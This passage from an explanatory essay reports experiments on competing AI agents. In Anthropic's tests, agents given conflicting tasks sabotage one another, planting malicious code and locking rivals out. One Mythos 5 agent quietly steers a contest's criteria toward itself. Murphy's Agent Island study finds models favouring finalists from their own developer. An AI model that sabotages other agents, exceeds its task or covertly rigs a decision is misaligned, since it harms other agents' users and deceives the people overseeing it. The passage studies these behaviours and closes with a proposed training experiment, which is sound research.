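Anthropic ran this four-hour test 120 times for each model. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

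In some of the runs with Mythos models that ended in a truce, one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that more capable models can take forceful action faster but aren't necessarily better at coordinating.

Each agent attacked the others because they stood in the way of its task, so the sabotage wasn't spite. It also depended on the agents mistaking conflicting instructions for hostility. Agents that realized this were often able to stop. Some apologized, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

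The agents couldn't easily compromise, since each needed the whole program to be in its own language. Some Mythos 5 agents solved this by holding a contest to see which version ran best, and the losers gave up their tasks. The agent writing in Rust proposed the contest partly because it expected to win, and it tried to choose criteria that favored it without making this obvious. The contest still let the agents avoid an endless fight.

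Agents can also harm each other without hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They sent up to 30 requests per second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. As in the contest models, each agent's effort mostly made things harder for the others.

### Votes for models from the same developer

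The Claude agents fought each other even though they were copies of one model. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game, based on the television show *Survivor*, in which models did favor others from the same developer. Seven models talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain. The rules force players to harm each other by voting someone out, but the models receive no reward for winning. The final voters have already lost and have nothing to gain from either result.

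Murphy analyzed 999 games with 49 models. When the finalists came from different developers, models from a finalist's own developer were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for it than other models were. The true figure is probably between 4.7 and 11.8 points.

| Finalist's developer | Extra support from the same developer's models | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | Yes |
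| Google | 10.4 points | No |
| xAI | 7.5 points | No |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | No |

This resembles kin discrimination, in which individuals direct help or harm according to relatedness, but the models may not have recognized their relatives at all. Since the game hid the players' identities, they could only have done so by what other models wrote and did, somewhat as wasp soldiers recognize kin by a membrane. Alternatively, models from one developer may have similar training and therefore similar standards for a good speech. They would then prefer each other's speeches even without considering who wrote them.

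Researchers could test this by having one model rewrite the final speeches in the same style while keeping the arguments. If the preference disappeared, style would have been the cue. They could also put a false developer's name on each finalist. Voters who followed the name would be favoring their developer and not just a familiar style.

The votes also can't show whether models voted to help a relative or to hurt an outsider, because a vote for one finalist is a vote against the other. Lehmann and colleagues found the same equivalence between altruism and spite when the number of places is fixed. But in Murphy's game a winner leaves no copies, so the preference has no effect on fitness. It could affect fitness in a system that kept the winning models and discarded the rest, because models from the same developer would then help each other survive.

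### Testing the scoring rule by itself

None of these experiments compared absolute and relative scoring while keeping everything else the same. Ramamoorthy and colleagues changed the available points and told models whether they were ahead, but the models faced a competitive evaluation throughout. Ma and colleagues introduced the zero-sum rule and the threat of removal together, so either could have caused the change. Because the losers came back unchanged for the next game, these studies measure how existing models behave in competition, not which dispositions competition would select for.

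A more direct experiment could put agents in groups of four and give them a task that earns points. Each agent could also give up 1 point to either take h points from a random group member or give that member h points. The option to help would guard against experimenter demand, as in the experiment by Watson and colleagues. The prompt would describe the choices without mentioning winners or rivals.

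After each round, researchers would train the agents on their results. Training would reinforce behavior that earned more than the group's average in half of the populations, and behavior that earned more than a fixed number of points in the other half. Everything else, including the prompt, would be identical.

With four agents, an attack improves the attacker's relative payoff only if h is greater than 3. The table shows how an attack changes the attacker's points and its lead over the average of the other three for two values of h.

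| Points taken (h) | Change in attacker's points | Change in lead over the others | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −0.33 | Harm declines under both rules |
| 5 | −1 | +0.67 | Harm spreads only under relative scoring |

If harm also spread under absolute scoring, its cause would have to be something other than rank, such as retaliation or a link between harmful behavior and skill at the task. To test for a spiteful preference, researchers could then move the trained agents to absolute scoring, as suggested in the previous section, and pair them with strangers who couldn't retaliate.
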